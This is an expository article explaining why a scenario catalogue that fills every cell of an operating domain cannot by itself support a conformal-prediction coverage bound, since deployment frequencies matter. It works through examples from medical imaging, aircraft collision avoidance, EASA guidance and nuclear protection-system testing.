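# Scenario coverage and deployment frequencies: why a complete scenario catalogue does not support a coverage bound by itself

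## What a coverage bound assumes and what a full scenario catalogue shows

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for putting a guaranteed error rate on the output of a predictive model. It returns a set of answers rather than a single answer, and the set contains the right one with at least a probability that the user picks in advance, commonly 90%. The guarantee holds however poor the model is, although a poor model produces large sets. The first textbook on the method, by Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer, dates from 2005, and researchers have since tried it on tissue slides, skin lesions and the controllers of dynamical systems. The method is appealing for safety arguments because it gives a number with a proof behind it, even for a neural network that nobody can analyse directly.

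The proof assumes that future cases will occur in the same proportions as the cases used in the calculation. Safety engineers often have a different kind of evidence, a catalogue of test scenarios with at least one entry for every combination of conditions the system should handle. The guarantee depends on how often each combination will occur once the system is in use, which the catalogue does not show.

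### How split conformal prediction works

The most common version is split conformal prediction. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives the procedure in full generality. A camera system that estimates the distance to the car ahead can serve as an example.

1. Train the model on one batch of data, then leave it alone.
2. Choose a score that measures how badly an answer fits the model's output. For the camera system, the score can be the gap in metres between the estimated distance and the true one.
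3. Collect a second batch of $n$ cases with known answers, the calibration set, and compute the score of each.
4. Choose an acceptable error rate $\alpha$. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold.
5. For a new case, return every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

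With 99 calibration cases and an error rate of 10%, $k$ is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 4 metres, the system then reports each new estimate plus or minus 4 metres, and the interval will contain the true distance with probability at least 90%. This probability is the coverage probability, and its guaranteed lower limit, $1-\alpha$, is the coverage bound.

The choice of score does not affect the bound, but a bad score makes the prediction sets needlessly large. If the calibration set is so small that $k$ is larger than $n$, there is no score at position $k$, and the method can only return every possible answer. At the 90% level, this happens with fewer than nine calibration cases.

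### Where exchangeability enters

The proof is short and concerns only ranks. Put the score of the new case together with the $n$ calibration scores, and suppose for simplicity that no two are equal. The new score then has some rank among the $n+1$, from 1 for the smallest to $n+1$ for the largest. It lies at or below the threshold exactly when its rank is $k$ or lower. If every rank is equally likely, the probability of that is

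$$\frac{k}{n+1} \;\ge\; 1-\alpha .$$

The argument depends on each case being "equally likely" to have the largest score. This follows from exchangeability, the assumption that shuffling the calibration cases and the new case would not change their joint probability. Distances, cameras and the quality of the model do not affect this step.

Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool. A deliberately assembled calibration set usually is not exchangeable with future cases. Suppose half the calibration cases show wet roads at night, and four in five future cases will. A wet night is then more likely in the last place in the sequence than in any other. If the camera system makes larger errors on wet nights, the new score tends towards the high ranks. Its possible ranks are then not equally likely, so 90% coverage no longer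 follows.

The 90% is also an average over calibration sets. Once the engineers have drawn one set and fixed the threshold, the coverage probability is a fixed number that may be slightly above or below the target. For independent draws from a continuous score distribution, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that this probability follows a Beta distribution with mean $1-\alpha$ and variance $\alpha(1-\alpha)/(n+2)$. At a 90% target, the standard deviation is about three percentage points with 99 calibration cases and just under one point with 1,000. More data reduces this variation, but if the data have the wrong mix of scenarios, the coverage probability only gets closer to 90% on that mix.

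The bound is also not an estimate of how often a system fails, though some control engineers have read it that way. They score a run as 1 if the system enters an unsafe region and 0 if it does not, and take the conformal guarantee as an upper limit on the probability of an unsafe run. Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, use a calibration set of two runs to show why this is wrong. When unsafe runs are common, the method meets its guarantee only by sometimes returning the set "safe or unsafe", which is always correct but uninformative. They recommend an ordinary binomial confidence interval for estimating a failure probability. This is good advice, but the binomial interval also assumes independent draws from one distribution, so it does not solve the problem of proportions.

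### Cells, support and the two meanings of coverage

A system's operational design domain (operating domain for short) is the stated set of conditions in which it is meant to work, described by parameters such as speed, weather or altitude. Dividing each parameter into ranges and combining the ranges produces cells, such as "wet road, night, 50 to 60 km/h". A scenario catalogue is a set of test or calibration cases sorted into these cells. Scenario coverage is the fraction of cells that contain at least one case, so it reaches 100% once no cell is empty. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) apply this criterion to aircraft collision avoidance in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*.

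"Coverage" has two meanings that are easy to confuse in a safety argument. Scenario coverage counts cells in the catalogue, while coverage probability is the chance that a prediction set contains the right answer for a future case. Scenario coverage can be 100% while coverage probability is 90%, 60% or any other figure. Coppola and Mazo point out that "coverage probability" also has an older meaning, the chance that a confidence interval contains an unknown parameter.

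A full catalogue shows the support, which is the set of conditions that can occur at all, whatever their frequency. Someone who has seen a die land on each of its six faces knows that all six can come up, but a list of those faces without counts doesn't show whether the die is fair. A full catalogue is a list of this kind. Its compilers can report that whatever cell a future case falls in, some earlier case fell there too.

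The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) treats completeness and representativeness as separate requirements in its guidance on machine learning. Applicants must show that their data are complete, meaning that they sufficiently cover the entire operating domain. To check this, EASA suggests dividing the input space into boxes and counting the data points in each. Applicants must also show that the data are representative, meaning that they were sampled independently and "according to the right distribution". For simple parameters such as altitude or time of day, EASA suggests standard statistical tests that compare the data with a known distribution. It treats both properties as prerequisites for deriving a bound on performance on unseen data.

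The two requirements can conflict. One completeness check EASA describes is to plot the data in two or three dimensions and see whether the points fill the plot evenly. If they cluster, the applicant should thin out the cluster or add cases elsewhere. Because real operation is seldom even, an applicant who follows this check strictly will make the data more uniform and so usually move its proportions away from those in operation.

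Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that weights can restore the bound when the distribution of cases changes between calibration and use. For this to work, every condition that can arise in use must have had some chance of appearing in the calibration data, and the user must know how much more or less common each condition is in use. A catalogue with no empty cells does much to meet the first requirement, but filling cells does not provide the frequencies needed for the second.

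### Coverage probability in use is a weighted average

A line of algebra shows how much the frequencies can matter. Suppose the engineers have calibrated the system and the threshold no longer changes. Number the cells from 1 to $K$. Let $c_k$ be the coverage probability in cell $k$, that is, the chance that the prediction set contains the right answer given that the new case falls in that cell. Let $q_k$ be the operating share of the cell, the proportion of cases in real use that fall in it. Every case falls in exactly one cell, so the law of total probability gives

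$$\text{coverage probability in use} \;=\; q_1c_1 + q_2c_2 + \dots + q_Kc_K .$$

For cases drawn like those in the catalogue, the coverage probability is the same sum with the catalogue shares $p_k$ in place of the $q_k$. Calibration controls only this catalogue-weighted sum. Angelopoulos and colleagues write the sum out for groups of cases and conclude that the bound holds for the weighted average, while coverage in single groups may fall below it.

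The operating shares are nonnegative and add up to one, so the coverage probability in use can lie anywhere between the smallest $c_k$ and the largest. Subtracting one sum from the other shows that the coverage gap between catalogue and use is at most the difference between the largest and smallest $c_k$, multiplied by the fraction of cases that would have to change cell to turn one mix into the other. The gap is therefore zero if the two mixes match or if every cell has the same coverage.

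The argument here assumes that $c_k$ is the same in the catalogue and in use, which means that cases inside a cell vary in the same way in both. This may not hold, since the cell "wet road, night" may contain drizzle in the catalogue and standing water in use. Making this assumption isolates the effect of the shares.

In a simplified version of the camera example, the operating domain has only two cells, dry road by day and wet road by night, and the catalogue draws half its cases from each. The engineers set the 4-metre threshold on the pooled scores. This makes the intervals wider than the easy dry-day cases need and too narrow for the hard wet-night cases, so they contain the true distance 98% of the time on dry days and 82% on wet nights. The catalogue average is 90%, as intended.

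| Mix of cases | Dry day | Wet night | Coverage probability | Misses per 1,000 cases | Scenario coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue | 50% | 50% | 90.0% | 100 | 100% |
| Use in a dry region | 95% | 5% | 97.2% | 28 | 100% |
| Use by a night delivery fleet | 20% | 80% | 85.2% | 148 | 100% |

The delivery fleet's figure is $0.20 \times 98\% + 0.80 \times 82\% = 85.2\%$, and the dry region's is $0.95 \times 98\% + 0.05 \times 82\% = 97.2\%$. The 90% bound holds here only if at least half of all use falls on dry days. Scenario coverage is 100% in every row, so an assessor cannot use it to determine which row applies. Ten thousand more cases, half from each cell, would make the 98% and 82% estimates more precise but would not show what share of use falls on dry days.

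The composition of the catalogue also affects the threshold. A catalogue of 999 dry days and one wet night is also full, as is one of 999 wet nights and one dry day. Calibrating on the first would give the system a threshold that suits dry days, and the coverage probability on wet nights would drop well below 82%. The system would have wide intervals everywhere if it were calibrated on the second. Whoever decides how many cases to put in each cell is therefore choosing the threshold, perhaps without knowing it.

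Even an error on the safe side, as in the dry region, has a drawback, because it makes the predictions vaguer. *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024) shows this on data with 15 types of biological cell. The calibration set held every type in equal proportions, but the test set did not, and the prediction sets contained the right type more often than the target required. After the researchers resampled the calibration set to correct the proportions, the coverage of standard conformal prediction fell to 89.6%, and the largest prediction set shrank from nine candidate types to five.

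Frequencies stop mattering in two situations. The first is when all the $c_k$ are equal. A better score can bring them closer together, for instance by dividing each error by the noise the model predicts under those conditions, so that the intervals widen on wet nights and narrow on dry days. How much this helps depends on the accuracy of the noise estimate, which is not guaranteed. The second is when every $c_k$ has its own lower bound, which requires a separate threshold for each cell and enough cases in each to set it. If coverage is at least 90% in every cell, the average is at least 90% for any mix of cells.

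Shrinking each cell to a single exact condition, so that no mix remains, fails when the parameters are continuous. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that any method which guarantees 90% coverage at every exact condition, whatever the distribution of the data, must return an infinitely long interval at least 90% of the time when the answer is a real number. A useful guarantee that holds regardless of how often each cell occurs therefore needs cells larger than a single condition, and it still depends on the frequencies of the conditions inside each cell.

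### The same images in new proportions: CAMELYON17

The identity holds for any way of sorting cases into cells. In medicine, the natural cells are often the correct answers themselves, such as tissue with a tumour and tissue without. Label shift occurs when the share of each answer changes but the distribution of cases with each answer stays the same. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) gives a common cause: the rates of many illnesses change over time even when the patient population does not.

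In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025), the preprint of a 2023 workshop paper, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker tested how such a change affects the bound. They used 50 digitised tissue slides from the CAMELYON17 collection. The slides came from five clinics and had their tumour regions marked. They cut the slides into patches of 256 by 256 pixels and trained five ResNet-34 networks, a standard type of neural network, on patches from clinics 1, 3 and 5 to decide whether a patch contains tumour. The networks were right on 97.56% of further patches from the same clinics.

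For calibration they drew 1,000 patches at random from 126,672, and repeated the draw ten times for each network, so each result is an average over 50 runs. Their score adds up the network's probabilities from the most likely label downwards until it reaches the true one. On test patches from the same three clinics, the prediction sets contained the right label as often as they should. The bound failed when they resampled that test set to change the proportions of the two labels.

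The researchers used the same slides, scanners, networks and calibration procedure, so in the identity the $c_k$ stayed fixed and only the $q_k$ changed. With only two labels, a random thousand patches almost certainly includes both, so support was preserved too. A catalogue sorted by label would have shown 100% scenario coverage before and after the resampling.

The experiment is better evidence that the effect exists than of its size. Mehrtens and colleagues plot the result as a curve, and their text states neither the new label proportions nor the shortfall. The curves begin at the accuracy of the networks, so for this dataset they show only targets above roughly 97.5%, which excludes the usual 90%. Still, the effect is in the direction that the algebra implies when the label with the lower coverage probability becomes more common.

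Their second dataset, HAM10K, shows how much coverage can vary between cells. It contains images of seven skin conditions, and the researchers calibrated on 500 images. The overall bound held, but the sets contained the right answer more often than the target for nevus, the common mole, and less often for each of the other six conditions, including melanoma. In a clinic with more melanoma patients and fewer harmless moles, coverage would fall below the bound even if the software stayed the same. The researchers also give a hypothetical example in which patients are 95% white and 5% black, and the coverage probabilities are 92% and 62% respectively. Average coverage is 90.5%, but it would be 77% in a clinic where half the patients are black.

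*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026), a later study using the CAMELYON17 data, measures such a spread. It compares several methods, all of which reach the 90% target overall. With 200 calibration cases, the prediction sets from one of the newly proposed methods contained the right label for 91.2% of images. The figure was 91.8% for images where the estimated reliability of the prediction was high and 74.5% where it was low. The overall figure is close to the high-reliability figure because most images were in that group. It would fall if a laboratory began to receive mostly low-reliability images.

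In a test separate from the resampling, Mehrtens and colleagues applied the networks to patches from clinics 2 and 4, which had supplied no training data, and the bound failed there as well. A new clinic can bring a different image-acquisition process, so a tumour patch from clinic 2 may not look like one from clinic 1. That difference changes the $c_k$ themselves, and possibly the shares too, so correcting the label proportions alone would not restore the bound. A fresh calibration set of 1,000 patches from the new clinics did restore it, because the calibration patches were again exchangeable with the cases to come.

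When only the proportions of diagnoses change, the authors have a remedy that needs no new images. If the hospital knows beforehand how often each diagnosis will occur, for example from past patient records, it can resample or weight the old calibration set to match those rates.

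## Aircraft collision avoidance: filling every cell of the operating domain

A hospital can correct its calibration set because its records show how common each diagnosis is. Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) designed a method for aircraft collision avoidance that doesn't need such records, because it requires only one case in every relevant cell.

Their case study is VerticalCAS, a system under development that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft, the intruder, comes too close. Its developers intend it as a successor to TCAS II, which many aircraft carry today. The DLR team used only data from their earlier simulations, which they pooled into a file of 1.97 million rows, each giving the state of an encounter at one moment.

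### From five variables to 76,416 cells

Engineers begin by grouping related parameters. For example, precipitation type and intensity could become one "precipitation condition", which leaves fewer combinations to fill. Engineers must also check that the grouping hides no difference that matters for safety. The team skipped grouping for VerticalCAS because five variables are enough to describe its encounters.

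The second step is to work out how the remaining parameters depend on each other. Some dependencies follow from physics and have an exact formula. Engineers estimate the others from data, using statistical models of how the parameters vary together. Such a model would contain the frequencies that a coverage bound needs, but the method makes little use of them. As Stefani and colleagues point out, a probability model does not change the coverage figure if every cell must hold a case regardless of its likelihood. Engineers can use the model to decide which empty cells to fill first and, if the certification authority agrees, to drop cells with a negligible probability. A bound for the remaining cells would then need a correction. If the dropped cells make up 1% of real use, the coverage probability in use could be up to one percentage point lower.

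The dependencies in VerticalCAS all follow from physics, so the team turned them directly into constraints, the third step. The first constraint removes encounters in which the aircraft are too far apart vertically to collide in the time left. With $\tau$ seconds to the closest approach, the largest altitude difference that still counts, in feet, is

$$h_{\max}(\tau) = \min(1500,\; 100 + 53.3\,\tau).$$

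Here 100 feet is the vertical threshold for a near mid-air collision, 53.3 feet per second (3,200 feet per minute) is the fastest climb or descent considered, and 1,500 feet is the edge of the operating domain. With ten seconds left, only altitude differences up to 633 feet count, while from about 26 seconds upwards the whole altitude range counts. The second constraint removes encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically.

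The second constraint seems slightly too broad to support Stefani and colleagues' claim that their constraints discard no safety-relevant combination. For example, it removes the case of an aircraft 50 feet below a level intruder and descending at 100 feet per minute, five seconds before they pass, because the two are moving apart vertically. They will still pass about 58 feet apart vertically, well inside the 100-foot threshold.

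The fourth step, binning, divides each variable into ranges. The altitude ranges are 30 feet high, slightly less than the height of an Airbus A320.

| Variable | Values | Ranges at first | Ranges in the final grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude difference | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
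| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | nine possible | 9 | 1 |
| **Number of cells** | | **55,296,000** | **192,000** |

Even if no two rows shared a cell, 1.97 million rows could fill at most 3.6% of the first grid. The team therefore reduced the previous advisory and the intruder's vertical rate to a single range each. The previous advisory serves to keep the system's advice consistent from one moment to the next. The vertical rate could be reduced because the intruder flies level in all their scenarios. This leaves 192,000 cells, which the constraints reduce to 76,416.

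Real intruders also climb and descend, and the previous advisory is still an input to the system. The intruder's vertical motion and the previous advisory can both vary within a single cell of the final grid, so two data sets could have the same number of cases in every cell and still differ in ways that affect the system's performance.

The last step is to compute scenario coverage over the cells that remain after applying the constraints. The method requires 100% coverage. If any cells are empty, it lists them, and engineers create new scenarios to fill them, run those scenarios and add them to the file.

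### One new row for each empty cell

Before the constraints, the data fill 6,455 of the 192,000 cells, or 3.36%, with an average of about 305 rows per filled cell. After the constraints, the data fill 2,001 of 76,416 cells, or 2.62%. The percentage falls because the constraints exclude 69% of the filled cells but only 60% of all cells. The authors expected a low figure, since they had not designed the earlier scenarios to cover the domain. They consider the list of 74,415 empty cells the useful result.

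Suppose that engineers work through this list and add exactly one row for each empty cell.

| | Existing file | After the additions |
|---|---|---|
| Rows | 1,970,000 | 2,044,415 |
| Constrained cells filled | 2,001 | 76,416 |
| Scenario coverage | 2.62% | 100% |
| Original rows as a share of the file | 100% | 96.4% |

Scenario coverage is now as high as it can be, but the new rows make up only 3.6% of the file and are the only evidence for 97.4% of the constrained cells. The remaining rows are the old ones, in the same cells as before. The 3.6% is a share of the whole file because Stefani and colleagues do not report how many of the original rows satisfy the constraints. The criterion requires only one row per cell, but in practice the engineers would add more, since a simulated encounter passes through a new cell every second as the time to closest approach decreases.

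The DLR team do not claim a coverage bound, but suppose someone used the completed file to calibrate a conformal predictor of the right advisory. A 90% target allows about 204,000 of the 2,044,415 rows to score above the threshold, and these could include all 74,415 new rows. The predictor could then miss the right advisory throughout the newly filled cells while average coverage on the file stayed at 90% and scenario coverage at 100%. Such an extreme result is unlikely, but it is compatible with both figures.

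A new catalogue with the same number of rows in every cell would not solve the problem. In half the cells, the pilot's own aircraft is climbing or descending at more than 1,600 feet per minute, so the same would be true of half the cases in the catalogue. The true proportion depends on the airspace and the fleet, and the grid does not show it. Researchers estimate such frequencies by building probabilistic models of aircraft encounters.

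Setting a separate threshold for each cell would avoid the need for operating shares. With nine calibration cases per cell, the minimum for a 90% target, this would take 687,744 cases, about a third of the number of rows in the existing file. Within each cell, the cases would have to vary as future cases do, including in the intruder's vertical rate and the previous advisory. The prediction sets might also be too large to be useful, because with nine cases the threshold is the highest of the nine scores.

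### What the authors claim for the criterion

Stefani and colleagues call their criterion "likelihood-agnostic" and contrast it with operational-profile testing, in which testers sample inputs at the rates expected in use. They acknowledge that treating all cells equally can direct effort towards regions that hardly ever occur in operation, and they address this with the optional filter for improbable cells. The filter uses a cell's frequency only to decide whether to keep it, so the remaining cells still count equally.

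They also call the criterion necessary but not sufficient for safety. A filled cell shows that the system ran under those conditions, but not that it gave the right advice. They cite an older model of software testing in which a test reveals a fault only if it runs the faulty code, the fault corrupts the program's state, and the corruption reaches the output. Filling a cell guarantees only that the code runs. They add that a neural network may treat two very different inputs as nearly the same, or two similar ones as very different, so tests spread evenly over the input parameters may cover the network's behavior unevenly.

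The case for ignoring likelihood is that rare conditions can be dangerous and are easy to miss. If a combination occurs in one encounter in a million, a random sample of a million encounters has a 37% chance of not containing it. Engineers who want to know how the system behaves under that combination have to create it deliberately. The DLR method is a good way to find such gaps, and it is proposed as one component of a safety argument. A coverage bound would be a separate component and would need other data.

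### EASA's two demands

EASA requires data to be both complete and representative. The DLR method addresses completeness but not representativeness, the property that depends on frequencies.

EASA's definition of the operating domain also includes frequencies. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the source of both demands, defines the domain as a set of operating parameters and the "range and distribution" within which the system should work. The VerticalCAS table above gives only ranges. The definitions of unusual cases also depend on frequencies. An edge case has one parameter with a rare value, and a corner case has at least two. Engineers cannot tell which of the 76,416 cells are corner cases without knowing how often the values occur.

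EASA also asks applicants for a generalisation bound, a limit on how far errors in operation may differ from errors during development. It says the theoretical bounds for large neural networks are often too loose to be useful without an unreasonable amount of training data. For now, it suggests bounds calculated from a large test set. Like the conformal bound, these hold only if the test cases occur in the same proportions as in operation.

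To find ways of checking both properties, EASA commissioned the MLEAP project from Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. The concept paper summarises the methods from the project's interim report. For completeness, besides plotting the data to look for gaps and clusters, these include:

- **Graph-based analysis**, which goes through the combinations of features in the data and identifies those that account for 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the cases.
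- **Sample-wise similarity analysis**, which compares two data sets, such as the training and test sets, to see whether they have the same characteristics.

The project also proposed both methods for assessing representativeness, together with entropy-based analysis, which looks for regions that are probably too complex for the data to represent well. Graph-based analysis can show that a catalogue is lopsided, but real use may be equally lopsided. Similarity analysis can reveal a mismatch with operation only if one of the two data sets comes from operation. If the engineers drew the training and test sets from the same unrepresentative pool, the two would match closely.

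The MLEAP Consortium's final report, *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), covers three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage on aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft. The researchers identified more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness, but none of the methods they tested could isolate even a few of them. They found the results encouraging overall but the information "fuzzy", and concluded that experts would have to interpret it. EASA says one of the main difficulties with completeness is getting reliable information about how the relevant phenomena are distributed. Leaving frequencies out of the completeness check therefore does not entirely remove the need for them.

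EASA has since begun to turn this guidance into rules. According to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), it published its first proposal on 10 November 2025. The EASA terms of reference base the work on the 2024 concept paper. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had yet to respond to them in September. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) has also released a new issue of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. The new issue extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operations with no human present. In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still listed this issue as "proposed", and the 2024 edition was then the latest final one.

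### Why one case was enough for ordinary software

The 2024 paper also asks applicants to evaluate a trained model on "all pairs of ODD [operational design domain] parameters". This resembles pairwise testing, the simplest kind of combinatorial testing. Most programs have too many possible inputs to test them all, so testers choose a small number $t$ and ensure that every combination of values of any $t$ parameters occurs in at least one test. The $t$-way coverage is the proportion of these combinations that occur in the tests.

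Three on-off switches, for example, have eight possible settings. Four tests cover all four on-off combinations for every pair of switches: one with all switches off, and three with exactly two switches on. The savings grow with the number of values. The final VerticalCAS grid has three variables with more than one range, which give 11,120 pairs of ranges. Before the constraints, 6,000 well-chosen rows could cover them all. The DLR criterion is three-way coverage, which needs at least 192,000 rows on the same grid.

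Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025), at Virginia Tech and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explain why testing each combination of inputs once is enough in ordinary software. Many software faults are deterministic, so a combination that triggers a failure does so every time. If a program always crashes when someone prints on both sides of A3 paper, one test with those two settings will expose the fault. Repeating the test adds nothing, and the tester doesn't need to know how often people print that way.

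A trained neural network can also be deterministic, giving the same advice for the same input, but each cell contains many inputs. One VerticalCAS cell spans 30 feet of altitude, 200 feet per minute of vertical rate and one second of time, and the network may be right in one part of it and wrong in another. If it is wrong in a tenth of the cell, a single random case has a 10% chance of revealing this. Raising that chance to 95% takes 29 cases per cell, or about 2.2 million cases for all 76,416 cells, slightly more than the number of rows in the DLR file. These tests would show where the network makes mistakes, but the number of mistakes per thousand flights would still depend on how often aircraft enter those cells.

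Set difference coverage extends combinatorial coverage to pairs of data sets. It is the fraction of the $t$-way combinations in one set that are missing from the other. Engineers could use it to find conditions in operational records that their catalogue lacks. A result of zero would mean that every combination in the records also occurs in the catalogue, but a combination could still be a hundred times as common in one as in the other.

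### From presence to frequency

Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues at NIST (2022) went further and counted how often each combination occurs, an approach they call combination frequency differencing. They developed it for machine learning, because what a model learns depends on how common an attribute is among examples that belong to a class and among those that do not. They demonstrated it on physical unclonable functions, circuits that identify a chip by tiny manufacturing variations. An attacker may be able to train a model to predict such a circuit's responses. In preliminary results, the method seemed useful for finding combinations of input bits with an unusually strong influence on the response.

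Engineers could compare a scenario catalogue with records from operation in the same way. If the operating sample is large enough to estimate the shares, this would give the difference between each cell's share of the catalogue and its share of the operating records.

Lanus and colleagues examined how frequencies affect training. They developed ways to measure how often combinations of feature values occur in a training set, and then studied how an uneven distribution, or skew, affects the resulting model. Their pilot study used one open-source data set and several classical machine learning algorithms. It led to three observations:

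- Skew sometimes made performance worse and sometimes made it better.
- Methods that rank features by their importance to the model did not predict the effect of skew.
- Adding more data did not necessarily remove the effect.

These are early results from a single data set, but they are a reason to doubt that an evenly filled catalogue is always best for training. They also suggest that engineers can't rely on a list of important features to decide which imbalances to correct.

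The study concerns training, not calibration, so it is not evidence about conformal bounds. How often a combination appears in the training data affects how accurate the model is in each cell. Even with the best possible training mix, a developer could get a misleading bound by calibrating on a catalogue with proportions that differ from those in deployment.

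## Nuclear reactor protection: a failure bound when tests and use differ

A nuclear reactor's protection system monitors quantities such as temperature, pressure and neutron flux, and shuts the reactor down when one of them leaves its safe range. A demand is an occasion on which the system has to act. Engineers sort demands into classes by the event that causes them, such as a burst coolant pipe or a loss of power, so a demand class corresponds to a cell in a scenario catalogue.

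British operators must estimate how likely a reactor's protection system is to fail on a demand, and if the system runs on a computer, the estimate has to include the software. One way to estimate the software's contribution is to test it on simulated demands. The result depends on the mix of demands in the tests, just as a coverage bound depends on the mix in the calibration set. Researchers have worked out how much the failure bound weakens when the test mix differs from the mix in use, and how many extra tests would guard against this.

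### What a run of failure-free tests proves

Suppose the software fails on a random demand with probability $f$, and the tests are independent. It then passes $N$ tests in a row with probability $(1-f)^N$. Engineers choose a small $\alpha$, such as 5%, and rule out every $f$ that would make a perfect run less likely than $\alpha$. The largest $f$ that remains is the bound. It solves $(1-f)^N=\alpha$, which gives very nearly

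$$f \;\le\; \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{N}.$$

At $\alpha=5\%$ the logarithm is about 3, so 3,000 failure-free tests give a bound of 0.001 with 95% confidence. This means that software with a failure probability above 0.001 would pass all 3,000 tests less than 5% of the time. For 99% confidence the logarithm is 4.6, and the same bound takes 4,600 tests. A bound ten times lower takes ten times as many tests. If the software fails once, the engineers correct it and start the tests again.

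This is the binomial confidence interval that Coppola and Mazo recommend, for the case of no failures.

### Drawing tests from the operational profile

Because $f$ is an average over real demands, engineers have to draw tests at random with the same probabilities as in actual use, which requires an operational profile, the full list of operating shares. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997), written for suppliers of the European Space Agency, defines statistical testing by this requirement. Engineers can simulate the physical system, replay a sample from the real process, or generate inputs from a probabilistic model. The method also helps with debugging, because the defects that would cause the most failures in use tend to turn up first. Kuball (2024), of the operator EDF Energy, describes the same practice today, which requires a checker that detects every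 failure.

The International Electrotechnical Commission, or IEC (2000), sets five conditions for the bound in an annex to IEC 61508, its standard for safety-related electronic systems:

- The distribution of the test data equals the distribution of demands during operation.
- The tests are independent of each other with respect to the cause of a failure.
- An adequate mechanism detects any failure.
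- There are more than 100 tests.
- None of them fails.

The first condition is difficult to meet, but a reactor protection system can meet the last four. It normally resets after each trip, so one test does not affect the next, and failures are easy to detect because every simulated event should trip the reactor.

The same annex also gives a formula for completeness, the probability that test runs have reached every property of a program when the number of properties is known and each run tests one at random. With 4,000 properties and 75,000 runs, the chance of having missed any is about 0.003%. This gives a confidence level for scenario coverage, but it assumes that every property is equally likely to be selected in each run. An engineer could use the same 75,000 runs for the failure bound only if real operation also used all 4,000 properties equally often.

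Engineers can also plan a sample from the operational profile so that it is complete. According to the University of Bristol's *Statistical testing validates new protection software for nuclear power stations*, the university's researchers showed between 2001 and 2004 how to define statistical tests that meet both a reliability target and traditional coverage criteria.

*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) calls the annex sparse and sometimes misleading. IEC is revising it, and voting on the third edition of this part of the standard closed on 13 November 2026. The draft, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), has a separate clause on when operating history is an effective guide to future use.

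### Sizewell B and Hinkley Point C

Sizewell B, on the English coast, has a computer-based primary protection system. Tooley and Stokes (1992), in *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]*, describe plans to test a representative set of its equipment in the second half of 1992, on a test harness from Rolls-Royce and Associates. Engineers put the system through 5,000 simulated demands to support a claimed failure probability of 0.001. By the formula, 5,000 tests without a failure give a bound of 0.0006 at 95% confidence and 0.0009 at 99%.

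For the UK EPR, a later design, EDF and Areva also proposed 5,000 tests on the equipment and offered to look into running 50,000 on a simulator as research. The regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, replied in *Protection System Independent Confidence Building Measures* that it still expected 50,000. EDF's 2017 plans for Hinkley Point C, quoted by the University of Bristol, include 50,000 tests on the final software and a 99% confidence level, which gives a bound just below one in ten thousand.

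Regulators do not accept such a figure as the whole safety case. A common position of nuclear regulators, revised in 2026 and available on the Office for Nuclear Regulation's website, states that an assessment must also consider how the developers specified, designed and coded the software.

All these bounds assume the right mix of demands. Most of these events are rare at any one plant, so engineers cannot estimate the mix by counting them for a few years. In a 2017 study for the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, researchers took their test conditions from the reactor's risk assessment. An error in the assessment's estimated frequencies would carry over into the tests.

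### The bound for a different mix of demands

Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, calculate what remains of the bound when the test shares and operating shares differ. Let $q_k$ be the operating share of class $k$, as before, $n_k$ the number of tests in that class and $f_k$ the probability that the software fails on a demand of that class. (Their own paper uses $p$ for the operating shares and $q$ for the failure probabilities.) The failure probability in use is again a weighted average:

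$$F = q_1f_1 + q_2f_2 + \dots + q_Kf_K .$$

The tests give no exact value for any $f_k$. They only rule out combinations under which a perfect run would be less likely than $\alpha$. The bound is the largest $F$ among the combinations that survive. Since $(1-f_k)^{n_k}$ is never larger than $e^{-n_kf_k}$, every surviving combination satisfies

$$n_1f_1 + n_2f_2 + \dots + n_Kf_K \;\le\; \ln(1/\alpha).$$

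The left-hand side is the average number of failures that such software would produce in the tests. At 95% confidence, a result with no failures therefore does not rule out software that would fail about three times on average.

Now imagine a pessimist who may distribute these three failures over the classes and wants to do the most harm in operation. One average failure in class $k$ corresponds to a failure probability of $1/n_k$ there, which adds $q_k/n_k$ to $F$. The pessimist starts with the class where this ratio is largest, because it is common in use for the number of tests it received. Bishop and Povyakalo picture the classes as bins. A bin is full when the software fails on every demand of that class, and the pessimist then moves on to the class with the next largest ratio. If the worst class has at least three tests, or five at 99% confidence, all the failures fit into its bin,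 and the result is

$$F \;\le\; \max_k\left(\frac{q_k}{n_k}\right)\ln(1/\alpha).$$

Writing $p_k=n_k/N$ for the share of the tests in class $k$ turns this into

$$F \;\le\; \max_k\left(\frac{q_k}{p_k}\right)\times\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{N}.$$

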